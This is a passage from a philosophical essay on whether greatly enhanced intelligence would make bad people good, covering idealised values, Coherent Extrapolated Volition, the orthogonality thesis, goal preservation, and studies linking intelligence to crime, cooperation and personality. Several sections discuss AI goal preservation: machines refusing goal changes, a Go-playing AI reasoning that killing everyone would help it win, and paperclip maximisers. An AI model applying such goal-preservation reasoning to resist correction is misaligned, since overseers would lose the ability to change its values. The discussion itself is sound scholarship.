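Sobel argued that having some kinds of knowledge prevents a person from having others. To know what it is like to live in a devout community whose members have never seriously considered leaving, a person would have to live that life without knowing the alternatives. But they would have to know both lives to compare it with life as a city lawyer. One proposed solution is to live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and then recover all the memories at once. But nobody knows what such a person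 would prefer, and the shock of remembering or the order in which the memories returned might influence their preference.

Rosati asked why anyone should defer to the person they would become if fully informed. People need a particular character to appreciate some experiences. Someone who had acquired the character needed to appreciate every possible life might have little in common with the original person, and might not be able to speak for them.

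*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) develops the problem with examples closer to strong enhancement. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world contains vast patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors, computing something that present-day Joe lacks the concepts to understand. The computation is probably not conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or whether his values have simply gone wrong.

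A more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It contains no false statements and no logical errors. An altruist who wants to know her idealised values must decide whether the ideal process includes reading it. If she reads it, she will approve of having done so. If she doesn't, she will think she had a narrow escape. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right process:

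- She could look for a process that is best whatever she thinks of it, such as acquiring full information. But she might acquire the same information in different orders and end up with different values.
- She could use the process she currently prefers. But she may be torn between several, or wrong about which is best.
- She could use the process that her idealised self would choose. But she needs a process to find out who her idealised self is. Many processes, including some kinds of brainwashing, also produce people who are glad to have gone through them.

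There may still be limits on the values a person could end up with. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible idealised version of himself would want to eat bricks or torture cats, even if those versions disagreed about much else. That limited agreement may be enough for a decent person. It does not help much with Stalin, because we don't know whether all his idealised selves would reject cruelty.

Carlsmith also mentions a friend who was upset to think that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend need not obey such a self. What a person would become is one more fact, and the person still has to choose how to respond to it. Bad people have the same freedom, so a dictator who learned that long reflection would make him gentle might decide for that reason not to reflect.

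### A toy model of reflection

A toy model helps separate how quickly someone reflects from where reflection leads. Let *x* be the weight a person gives to other people's interests, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as to his own). Each round of reflection changes *x* to a new value, *x'*.

Under what might be called the shared-target rule, each round moves a person halfway to 0.8:

x' = x + 0.5(0.8 − x)

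Under an entrenching rule, each round pushes people further in the direction they already lean:

x' = x + 2x(1 − x)(x − 0.5)

The part (x − 0.5) is negative for anyone who starts below 0.5 and positive for anyone who starts above it, so it sets the direction. The part x(1 − x) makes the steps shrink near 0 and 1. Two people who start at 0.4 and 0.6 change as follows:

| Rounds of reflection | Shared target, from 0.4 | Shared target, from 0.6 | Entrenching, from 0.4 | Entrenching, from 0.6 |
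|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.788 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 6 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Under the shared-target rule, the two people soon become almost identical, and anyone else would also end up at 0.8. Under the entrenching rule, two people who began fairly close together end up almost as far apart as possible. If greater intelligence only lets people get through more rounds in a year, they end up with the values they would have reached anyway, but sooner, so under the entrenching rule a more intelligent Stalin would become ruthless faster.

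One good answer for a defender of the convergence claim is that all humans might start above 0.5. Even the entrenching rule would then make everyone good, because no one would start low enough to get worse. This expresses the idea that a common human nature is enough for convergence. Most people might well start above 0.5, but Stalin seems unlikely to have done so.

The other answer is that intelligence may change the rule. A cleverer person might notice that he keeps finding reasons for what he already wanted, and start to correct for it. Real reflection probably includes both forces, and the two rules can be combined:

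x' = x + 2x(1 − x)(x − 0.5) + k(0.8 − x)

Here *k* is the strength of the pull towards the shared target. If *k* is 0.1, the person who starts at 0.4 still gets worse and ends up at about 0.10. If *k* is 0.2, that person and everyone else who starts low improve until they reach about 0.96. In this model, people can get stuck at a bad level only when *k* is below about 0.17.

These numbers describe an invented equation, not a real mind, but they make the disagreement more precise. A defender of convergence can admit that thinking often entrenches bad values, as long as the shared pull is strong enough to overcome this in everybody. Greater intelligence could strengthen the pull by exposing factual errors, but it could also strengthen the entrenchment by making people better at rationalising. The convergence claim holds only if the first effect outweighs the second even in people who start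 with bad values.

### What Coherent Extrapolated Volition does with disagreement

Yudkowsky (2004) did not know whether people's idealised wishes would agree, so he had to plan for both possibilities in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His plan is based on what we would wish for if we knew more and thought faster, but also "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

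The moral result depends heavily on the condition about being the people we wish we were. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man called Fred wants to kill Steve and gives noble reasons for it. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred's real motive is hatred, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, then Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred ultimately wants. But this works only because Fred already wishes to hate less. Someone proud of his hatred would have no such wish for the AI to draw on.

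Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction about what someone would want:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far those wishes conflict with each other.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he or she is now.

Where people's idealised wishes disagree, or nobody can predict them, the AI should leave the options open and let people decide for themselves. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might balance a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, that would be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

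In the same essay, Yudkowsky demotes some of these rules to suggestions that humanity might adopt later. He is firmer that if there is no agreement to find, because humanity does not want anything coherent, the project should stop safely and not invent an answer.

He does give some reasons to expect agreement. He expects people's mistakes to be corrected, and he expects hatreds to cancel out while the wishes of people such as Gandhi, who loves everyone, add up. Like his 2001 argument about selfish wishes, the second reason is about the total across billions of people, some of whom might still be full of hatred.

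Yudkowsky also worries that only 20% of people might become nice when extrapolated, leaving the other 80% as what he calls "bastards". He doubts that most people have no wish to be better, but he calls the intuition behind this doubt "worthless reasoning". He allows for a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers might try again from a different starting point, such as an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. These precautions would make little sense if enough intelligence were sure to make everyone good.

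### Agreeing on something bad

If the 80% stay selfish, Yudkowsky suggests they might approve a rule letting anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The rule would not harm any voters, so only the 20% who cared about fairness would object. The majority might also agree to take away the minority's vote.

Enhanced people could similarly all come to think that the interests of the unenhanced matter much less than their own. They could give reasons that sound respectable, such as their own richer experiences and longer plans, or the poor decisions that ordinary people make, and none of them would lose anything by agreeing. Most humans now think it acceptable to kill chickens for food. They may be right, but the fact that so many of them agree is weak evidence, because chickens had no say. Unenhanced people would have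 trouble telling whether the enhanced had discovered a moral truth or found a convenient excuse.

People can also converge on the same values and still fight. Sobel explains that, on Smith's notion of convergence, fully rational people would have converged if each of them wanted only his or her own pleasure. They would agree completely about what kind of thing is worth wanting, but they would have very little reason to help one another. Such agreement can itself cause conflict, as when everyone wants the last slice of cake for himself.

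*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether future people with power would deliberately steer towards a nearly ideal world, and whether there would be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Such convergence requires most people with power to agree, to be right about what makes the future good, and to care enough to pursue it. Enhanced people who all gave little weight to the interests of unenhanced people would agree with one another but be wrong about what makes the future good.

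The essay also considers a world where only some people reach the right view, or where people are only partly motivated by it, and the different groups trade and compromise. Forethought thinks this is more likely to lead to a nearly ideal future than full convergence is. But it depends on the people with good values having something to trade, and unenhanced people might not.

### What realists and anti-realists should expect

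It may seem that moral realists should expect convergence and anti-realists should not, because enough intelligence ought to find any moral facts there are. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan describes a common argument that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts. A realist who accepts this argument must think that such people would agree about morality.

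But a realist can allow that people might converge without predicting that they will. The moral facts might be too hard for even ideal humans to discover, or people who start with badly distorted intuitions might never discover them. A realist who does expect agreement should mainly expect people to agree in their *judgements*. On Parfit's view, nothing guarantees that someone who sees the truth will act on it, and people with psychopathy offer some reason to doubt that everyone would. Motivational internalism would help the realist only a little, since it implies only that people have some motive to act on their moral judgements.

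Agreement would not prove realism either. Baumann supposes that Parfit succeeded and that the best moral theories give the same verdict on every act. Their defenders would still disagree about *why* acts are right or wrong, since consequentialists cite the outcomes and Kantians cite the principles that everyone could will. He compares this to rival scientific theories that fit all the same evidence, which some philosophers take as a reason to doubt that either theory describes reality. Shared verdicts would still be enough for deciding whom to enhance, because whether an enhanced dictator stopped killing people would matter much more to those around him than his reason for stopping.

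Anti-realists don't think there are moral facts for informed people to discover and agree on, so they should expect agreement only as far as people share underlying values or can benefit from the same rules. That agreement might be extensive, since nearly all humans want safety, company and respect, and even rivals with very different goals often do better by keeping promises. But rules that people follow for their own benefit tend to protect those who can retaliate, and a greatly enhanced person might have little to fear from anyone else.

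An anti-realist can still call Caligula evil and try to stop him, but has no reason to think that Caligula would come to agree. A realist can also say that Caligula is mistaken, but should be almost as unsure whether any amount of intelligence would correct the mistake.

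## Can a person become far more intelligent and keep bad goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that great intelligence can serve terrible goals. He calls his view the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. Nearly every point on the graph represents a mind that could exist in principle. One such mind would be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on an island.

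### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom says "more or less any" level of intelligence and "more or less any" goal because there are a few exceptions. A mind that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, but neither exception rules out a brilliant tyrant.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, since someone who plans well can plan for any end. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think certain goals are irrational in themselves. Parfit, for example, imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays.

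Bostrom allows that there could be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. This makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also limits what we can learn from it about people. If the human abilities to plan and to understand morality depend on the same parts of the brain, improving one might improve the other.

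Bostrom also draws support from Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. On this view, a ruler who learns that a province is starving will send grain only if he wants something that sending it would achieve, such as fewer deaths or less unrest. If Hume was right, greater intelligence could give Stalin any number of true beliefs without giving him a new motive. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Beliefs that motivate people by themselves might still be outweighed by a stronger desire, or a person might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs.

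In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Bernard Williams defended a related view, that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. A man who wants gin has no reason to drink the petrol he mistakes for gin, because his wish to drink it depends on a false belief. On this view, if no sound deliberation would lead Stalin from his existing concerns to sparing his rivals, he has no reason to spare them, and others can call him brutal but cannot say he has reasoned badly.

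Williams's view leaves more room for a bad person to change than this example suggests. He counted loyalties and emotional habits, as well as desires, among the things a person already cares about, and he thought imagination could create new desires and dissolve old ones. A Stalin with some buried affection or shame might therefore have a reason to change that he had never noticed, and greater intelligence might help him find it.

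### The pill that Gandhi refuses

Even people who could change their goals may have a strong reason not to. *Preference stability*, an article on goals in AI systems, illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that he would commit murders after taking it and he doesn't want anyone murdered. He might be delighted with his new outlook if he took the pill, but he has to decide using the values he has now.

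Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity", and most writers call it goal preservation. Dung gives an everyday example. Someone who wants his football team to win has a reason not to stop wanting it, because he might then join the other side. In symbols, if *U* measures how well things go by a person's present values, that person accepts a change only if

E[U | change] > E[U | no change]

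where E means the average result he expects. His new values matter only through what they would lead him to do.

Stalin could reason in the same way about a pill that would make him kind. A kind Stalin might release his prisoners and tolerate his rivals, who might then remove or kill him. This would be a disaster by his present values, so he would refuse the pill. A more intelligent Stalin would foresee the danger more clearly and be harder to trick into taking it.

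Stalin would probably want a pill that made him more intelligent, since intelligence helps with almost any goal. But if he believed the convergence claim, that great intelligence makes anyone good, he would expect the pill to make him kind too. He might refuse it, or look for a form of enhancement that left his ambitions alone. Armstrong makes a similar point about AI designers in *General Purpose Intelligence*. If all very intelligent machines ended up with the same goals, this would have to happen even when their designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it.

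Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires people to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that someone who abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal he has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she does not press it, she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and needs to keep that desire to get one.

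The critic seems right about anyone who cares now how things will turn out later, as Gandhi and Stalin both did. In any case, Southan and his co-authors argue only that dropping a goal need not be irrational. They do not predict that intelligent agents will drop their goals, and Southan agreed in the discussion that a pure egoist might want to remain one even if there are moral facts. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents whose desires were chosen at random, and found that instrumental rationality still biased them towards keeping those desires.

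Outside pressure can overcome an agent's tendency to keep its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and is captured by a stronger machine that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the prisoner adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the prisoner refuses. The prisoner agrees because this produces more paperclips. Other people can put similar pressure on a tyrant, but only if they are stronger than he is, and enhancing his intelligence would leave fewer people who are.

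### From possible minds to human brains

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. Armstrong says he is not trying to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely within one mind over time. The thesis implies that a brilliant mind could have Stalin's goals, but it leaves open whether enhancing Stalin's brain would produce such a mind.

If true, the thesis refutes the claim about every possible mind but leaves open the claims about every human and almost every human. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who write about AI for defending only the possibility of an intelligent machine with bad goals and then treating such machines as likely. It would be the same mistake to argue that an enhanced person *could* stay cruel and conclude that he probably would.

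Bostrom himself stresses how alike humans are. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a television comedian, had very similar minds in his view, compared with the full range of minds that could exist, and their brains would look nearly identical even under a microscope. The sand-counter and the paperclip maximiser are far outside the narrow human range, so they provide little evidence about whether a person would keep bad goals after becoming far more intelligent.

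Armstrong's examples are more relevant because they are human. He lists saints, serial killers, firefighters and the crowds who used to enjoy public torture. He infers that if any person has ever had a goal, somebody could build a machine of roughly human intelligence with the same goal. He also notes that eminent scientists have differed widely in their morals. Charles Darwin was humanitarian, Isaac Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, an army doctor, directed Japan's biological weapons experiments on prisoners.

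As a counterpoint, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But Nazi laws drove many of those scientists out of their posts for being Jewish, and they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose the regime. Lists of famous names are poor evidence about how often intelligence and goodness go together. Ishii's case is enough to show that a capable scientist can do monstrous things, though he was far less intelligent than a strongly enhanced person might be.

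Goals could also settle into a few patterns as people became more intelligent. Häggström, crediting Armstrong with the idea, pictures an agent's goals as a point that moves as the agent reflects and eventually stops. If the orthogonality thesis applies to this process too, the point can stop almost anywhere. If all agents eventually discover and obey one true morality, it can stop in only one place. There might also be several stopping places, and an agent's initial goals would determine which one it reaches, as in the toy model of entrenchment.

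That middle possibility seems quite plausible for humans. An enhanced Stalin might give up many of his aims and still end up with cruel ones. The choice of whom to enhance would then matter a great deal, even though nobody kept their original goals.

### Goals that people only half know

Goal preservation works best for an agent that knows exactly what it wants. People seldom do, and Bostrom thinks this is often why they seem happy to let their values drift. People also make choices they know will change what they value. A couple may decide to have a child they do not yet love, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it is born.

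Some people want different goals. Bostrom's example is someone whose final goals include becoming a person motivated by compassion. Such a person would gladly take the kindness pill. Others have conflicting goals and would give one up to make the rest easier to satisfy.

An invented example shows how much conflict can matter. Suppose a ruler cares about power and about his daughter's love, and scores his success at each from 0 to 1. As things stand he scores 0.9 for power and 0.2 for love. He expects that a kindness pill would change the scores to 0.5 and 0.9. His decision depends on how much weight he gives to each:

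| Weight on power | Weight on love | Value of refusing | Value of taking the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The ruler takes the pill if power makes up less than about 64% of what he cares about. Whether he takes it or refuses it, he judges it by his present goals, just as Gandhi does. So goal preservation implies that a bad person would refuse to become better unless something he already wanted gave him enough reason to accept.

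The same reasoning applies to good people. Gandhi wanted Indian independence as well as nonviolence. If he had cared enough about independence and become convinced that violence would bring it much sooner, he might have taken a pill that removed his scruples. Greater intelligence could help a person see such conflicts, but it would not ensure that they chose the kinder goal.

People's deepest aims do change through reading and argument. Stalin trained for the priesthood as a young man and became a Marxist revolutionary after reading banned books. His willingness to revise his goals did not make him good. Armstrong describes a less reflective change, in which people who have to serve someone else's aims come to adopt them, as some hostages do with their captors. An official who arrests innocent people to keep his job may come to believe the arrests are justified.

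A person who wants to keep a goal may also be unable to. *Preference stability* allows for agents that want to improve themselves without changing their goals but do not know how. Nobody can inspect a human brain and confirm that a devotion to nonviolence will survive a large increase in intelligence, so an enhanced Gandhi would be at some risk of value drift, an unplanned change in what he cared about.

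### Does intelligence include questioning one's goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out an important ability, that of asking whether a task's goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because he realises that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, or he may stop playing because something more important has come up.

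Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals, from general intelligence, which is broader. They accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they object to arguments that AI might exterminate humanity, because they think these arguments use general intelligence to explain why a machine would be dangerous and instrumental intelligence to explain why it would never reconsider its goals. They imagine a superhuman Go-playing machine that works out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. They ask why a machine that can think so widely could not also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Any line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't looks arbitrary to them.

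Häggström answers that the machine can consider such thoughts, but would judge what is better or worse by its own goal. If that goal is only to win as many games as possible, nothing matters more than winning. He suspects that people revise their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. He thinks a person who understood himself better might become more rigid. He names a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to buy heroin as one of the closest human approximations to a single-minded machine.

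This answer is more convincing about machines than about people. A person has several goals and can use some of them to criticise others, as when a man asks whether his career is worth making his children afraid of him. Müller and Cannon are surely right that people do this, and more intelligent people may do it better. But this questioning leads a person towards kindness only if he already cares about something that favours kindness. Someone whose other goals are pride and revenge can question his ambition thoroughly and still keep it.

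An objective moral standard could avoid this problem if sufficiently intelligent agents always discovered it and acted on it. Häggström calls these conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they hold. He admits that if they do, much of his argument fails.

Dung thinks that moral realism and a strong form of motivational internalism would not make a superintelligence good, even if both were true. In a 2020 survey that he cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% did so for internalism, against 45% for the opposing view. Internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a brilliant killer says that killing is wrong and then kills without hesitation, a strong internalist concludes that he did not sincerely judge it wrong. The killer would be just as dangerous, and he could still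 give excellent ethical advice and write excellent papers on moral philosophy.

Dung also considers the objection that humans regularly change their final goals. One of his replies is that our truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This reply tells us little about Stalin, because the desire to dominate others varies far more between people than those drives do.

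In his other reply, Dung allows that intelligence and final goals might be orthogonal in machines "but not in humans". Engineers can train many AI systems to pursue almost any reward, such as a high score in a video game, and a system's skill does not determine which reward it pursues. Human goals, however, may depend on intelligence. So someone could accept Dung's whole defence of the orthogonality thesis and still believe that enhancement would make people good.

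The philosopher Peter Railton, as Dung reports his view, suggests that people learn to respond to facts and to moral considerations together, and that each kind of learning depends on the other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a child might have trouble growing up highly intelligent without also becoming morally sensitive. It is less clear how greater intelligence would change an adult like Stalin, who had already done most of this learning and become both capable and ruthless.

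### Working out what a vague goal means

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) gives the most detailed argument that intelligent agents would reason their way to better goals. It starts from the fact that most goals are vague. A machine told to maximise paperclips would have to work out whether staples count, and whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left for it to hold. Nobody could write down every answer in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

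Learning a final goal seems impossible because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its goal because the goal fails to meet some deeper standard, then meeting that standard was already its real goal. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Yet people seem to learn better goals. When Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value company over money, most readers think he has changed what he fundamentally cares about and is better for it.

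Petersen's solution is coherence. An agent can look for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs, its plans and its other aims, without treating any of them as beyond question. The rest of his argument explains how this search could lead to ethics:

1. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves.
2. Software can copy itself, so an intelligent machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goals.
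3. Looking backwards, it would see its human designers as predecessors whose goals it had inherited, and would find no sharp line between their goals and those of other people.
4. It would therefore try to make its own goals cohere with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The point about vague goals fits humans well. Stalin wanted power and socialism, but these goals are too vague to settle whether power includes being loved or whether socialism requires that peasants have enough to eat. A more intelligent Stalin could work out what he wanted in much more detail, but he might decide that power means nobody can resist him, and that this should come before all his other aims. Petersen accepts that coherence may not be enough for goodness, since Gibbard's Caligula seems perfectly coherent.

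Petersen therefore relies on the lack of sharp boundaries between agents to get from coherence to ethics, and this step fits humans least well. He admits that it is "hard going" to deny any deep distinction between human persons, who have separate bodies. An enhanced Stalin would still have only one body and could easily tell his own pain from a prisoner's.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His main exception is a machine whose goal is so simple that the machine would not need to learn it. Few humans have goals that simple, so this exception would rarely apply to enhanced people. But unless they could copy themselves as software can, they would lack the main reason Petersen gives for treating others' goals as one's own.

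## Do more intelligent people behave better today?

Even if a machine could combine any level of intelligence with any goal, more intelligent people might still tend to have better goals. Nobody can test this at the levels that strong enhancement would reach, but researchers have been comparing people of low, average and high intelligence for about a century. If greater intelligence makes people good, the most intelligent people alive should already behave somewhat better than everyone else.

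Most of the results are correlations. A correlation (*r*) of −0.2 between intelligence and cruelty, for example, would mean that people who score one standard deviation higher in intelligence score 0.2 standard deviations lower in cruelty on average. Intelligence would then account for only 4% of the variation in cruelty, so there could still be many intelligent people who are cruel.

### Violent crime

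The clearest link between intelligence and good conduct is in criminal records. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by …?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) used national registers to study 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. The men had taken an intelligence test at about 18, when they reported for compulsory military service, and were scored on a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The study counted their convictions up to 2009 for violent offences such as assault, robbery and homicide, but not sexual offences.

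In the families with brothers, men with a violent conviction scored 3.8 on average, compared with 5.2 for the others, a gap equivalent to about 10 IQ points. The conviction rate fell at every step up the scale, so men with very low scores did not account for the whole pattern.

Clever men might simply come from calmer homes. Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town, and the coefficient linking test scores to convictions hardly moved, from −0.19 to −0.18. But these are crude measures of a childhood, so the researchers also compared brothers, who share much more. The link weakened as the brothers had more in common:

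| Who is compared | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Men in general | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers raised together | −0.10 |

By a rough conversion, the data imply that about 5.5% of men with average scores had a violent conviction. For men one standard deviation above average, the predicted rate is about 2.4% with a coefficient of −0.19 and about 3.6% with −0.10.

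Errors in the test explain some of the drop, because brothers have similar scores and chance errors therefore make up more of the difference between them than between unrelated people. Frisell and colleagues calculated that errors alone would have reduced the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The rest of the drop probably reflects family background. About half of the original link remains, but intelligence may not be the cause. Full brothers differ genetically, so the more intelligent brother may also have been born less impulsive.

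Convictions are also an imperfect measure of violence, since they depend on the offender getting caught. Frisell and colleagues think that less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, less deceptive under questioning and less successful in court. These differences can't fully explain the link between lower intelligence and convictions, because earlier studies found a similar link when people reported their own offences.

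Better prospects could explain much of what remains. Many criminologists think that low intelligence leads to crime partly through failure at school. A man who does well at school and gets a good job has more to lose from a prison sentence and less need to rob anyone. If so, raising his intelligence could keep him out of trouble without making him care more about other people. That would still be a benefit, and a good reason to help children who struggle at school. But the effect depends on courts and employers making violence a bad choice. Stalin used violence to stay in power, and no Soviet court was going to convict him.

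### Cooperation when it pays

Experiments can separate motives better than court records can. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports how 792 people, mostly university students, played simple games for money. In the main experiment, participants took a test of abstract reasoning and returned two days later to play against people with similar scores. They didn't know how the researchers had grouped them.

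One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups. The low-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points and often ended the cooperation.

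So the more intelligent players behaved much better. But the researchers also ran a version with only a 50% chance of another round, and there cooperation stayed low in both groups, apart from one high-scoring session in which it climbed. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose there are two kinds of player, one who always defects and one who cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. The table shows the points a player can expect from one partner:

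| Player and partner | 75% chance of another round | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 192 | 96 |
| Defector meets cooperator | 125 | 75 |
| Cooperator meets defector | 87 | 37 |
| Defector meets defector | 100 | 50 |

In the longer game, cooperating gains 67 points against a cooperator and loses 13 against a defector, so it is the better choice if more than about 16% of partners are cooperators. In the shorter game it gains only 21 points and still loses 13, which raises the threshold to about 38%. The high-scoring players, whom the researchers described as "not unconditional cooperators", cooperated reliably where cooperation was most clearly in their own interest.

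The players' stated motives fit this reading. After the games, the two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, made people more cooperative at the start, but the effect wore off, which is the opposite of the pattern for intelligence.

A defender of enhancement could fairly say that motives hardly matter if people keep their agreements. Much ordinary decency is cooperation of this kind, and a world of people who understood its benefits would be better than ours in many ways. But the players in the experiment had partners who could punish them, while an enhanced person would often deal with people who could not.

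Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues give some reason to worry about this in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. When they told players how intelligent their partners were, players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less intelligent. In another game, both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred. The differences in ability in such experiments are tiny compared with the gap that strong enhancement would create.

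### Kindness when it does not pay

A trust game comes closer to testing whether intelligent people care about others. One player sends money to a stranger, who can send some back or keep it all. They play only once, so the second player gains nothing by returning money. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Stephen Burks and others in which people with higher IQs sent more money when they went first. When they went second, they returned more to partners who had been generous and less to partners who had been stingy.

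Sending money may be a clever investment, but that doesn't explain returning it, so this is modest evidence that more intelligent people are fairer even when fairness costs them money. It suggests reciprocity more than kindness, since they also gave less to people who had treated them badly. A ruler who rewards loyalty generously and punishes slights harshly would fit this pattern.

Personality questionnaires measure concern for others more directly, though they rely on people to describe themselves honestly. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* (Fries, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. It compared their Honesty-Humility scores with those of three large groups from earlier studies. This trait is very close to the kind of goodness at issue here, since its creators define it partly as treating others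 fairly even when one could get away with exploiting them.

The Mensa members scored 0.28 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than all three groups. They described themselves as more sincere and fair, and less greedy. They did not differ consistently in agreeableness, and they were less sentimental.

The Honesty-Humility result is encouraging, but the participants chose to join Mensa and to answer a long survey, so they may not resemble other people with high IQs. The gap was more than twice as large with one comparison group as with another, which suggests that the result depended heavily on who took part.

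Results from a much larger body of data are mixed. *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, an appendix to Stanek and Ones's book *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), combined hundreds of studies and found almost no link between general mental ability and agreeableness as a whole (*r* = −0.01, from 329,621 people). The correlation with compassion, one part of agreeableness, was much higher, at 0.26. If that figure is right, more intelligent people do tend to care more about others.

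But the compassion figure comes from only 17 samples totaling 357,568 people, so one or two enormous samples must supply nearly all the data. The largest study included was Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students, and Stanek and Ones note that some of their results became weaker when they left it out. The correlation with compassion also becomes negative (−0.07) when intelligence is measured as fluid ability, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems and the closest match to intelligence in the narrow sense. In a smaller study, *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (2024), people with higher cognitive ability were moderately less agreeable (*r* = −0.24).

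These numbers provide some support for the view that intelligence brings compassion, and some for the opposite view. Most likely, any general effect is small and the results depend heavily on how researchers define kindness and whom they ask.

### Dark traits

Psychologists have also studied the opposite of kindness. What they call the dark triad is a set of three traits that people have to varying degrees: psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness), narcissism (self-importance and a wish to dominate) and Machiavellianism (cold manipulation). Some psychologists add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering.

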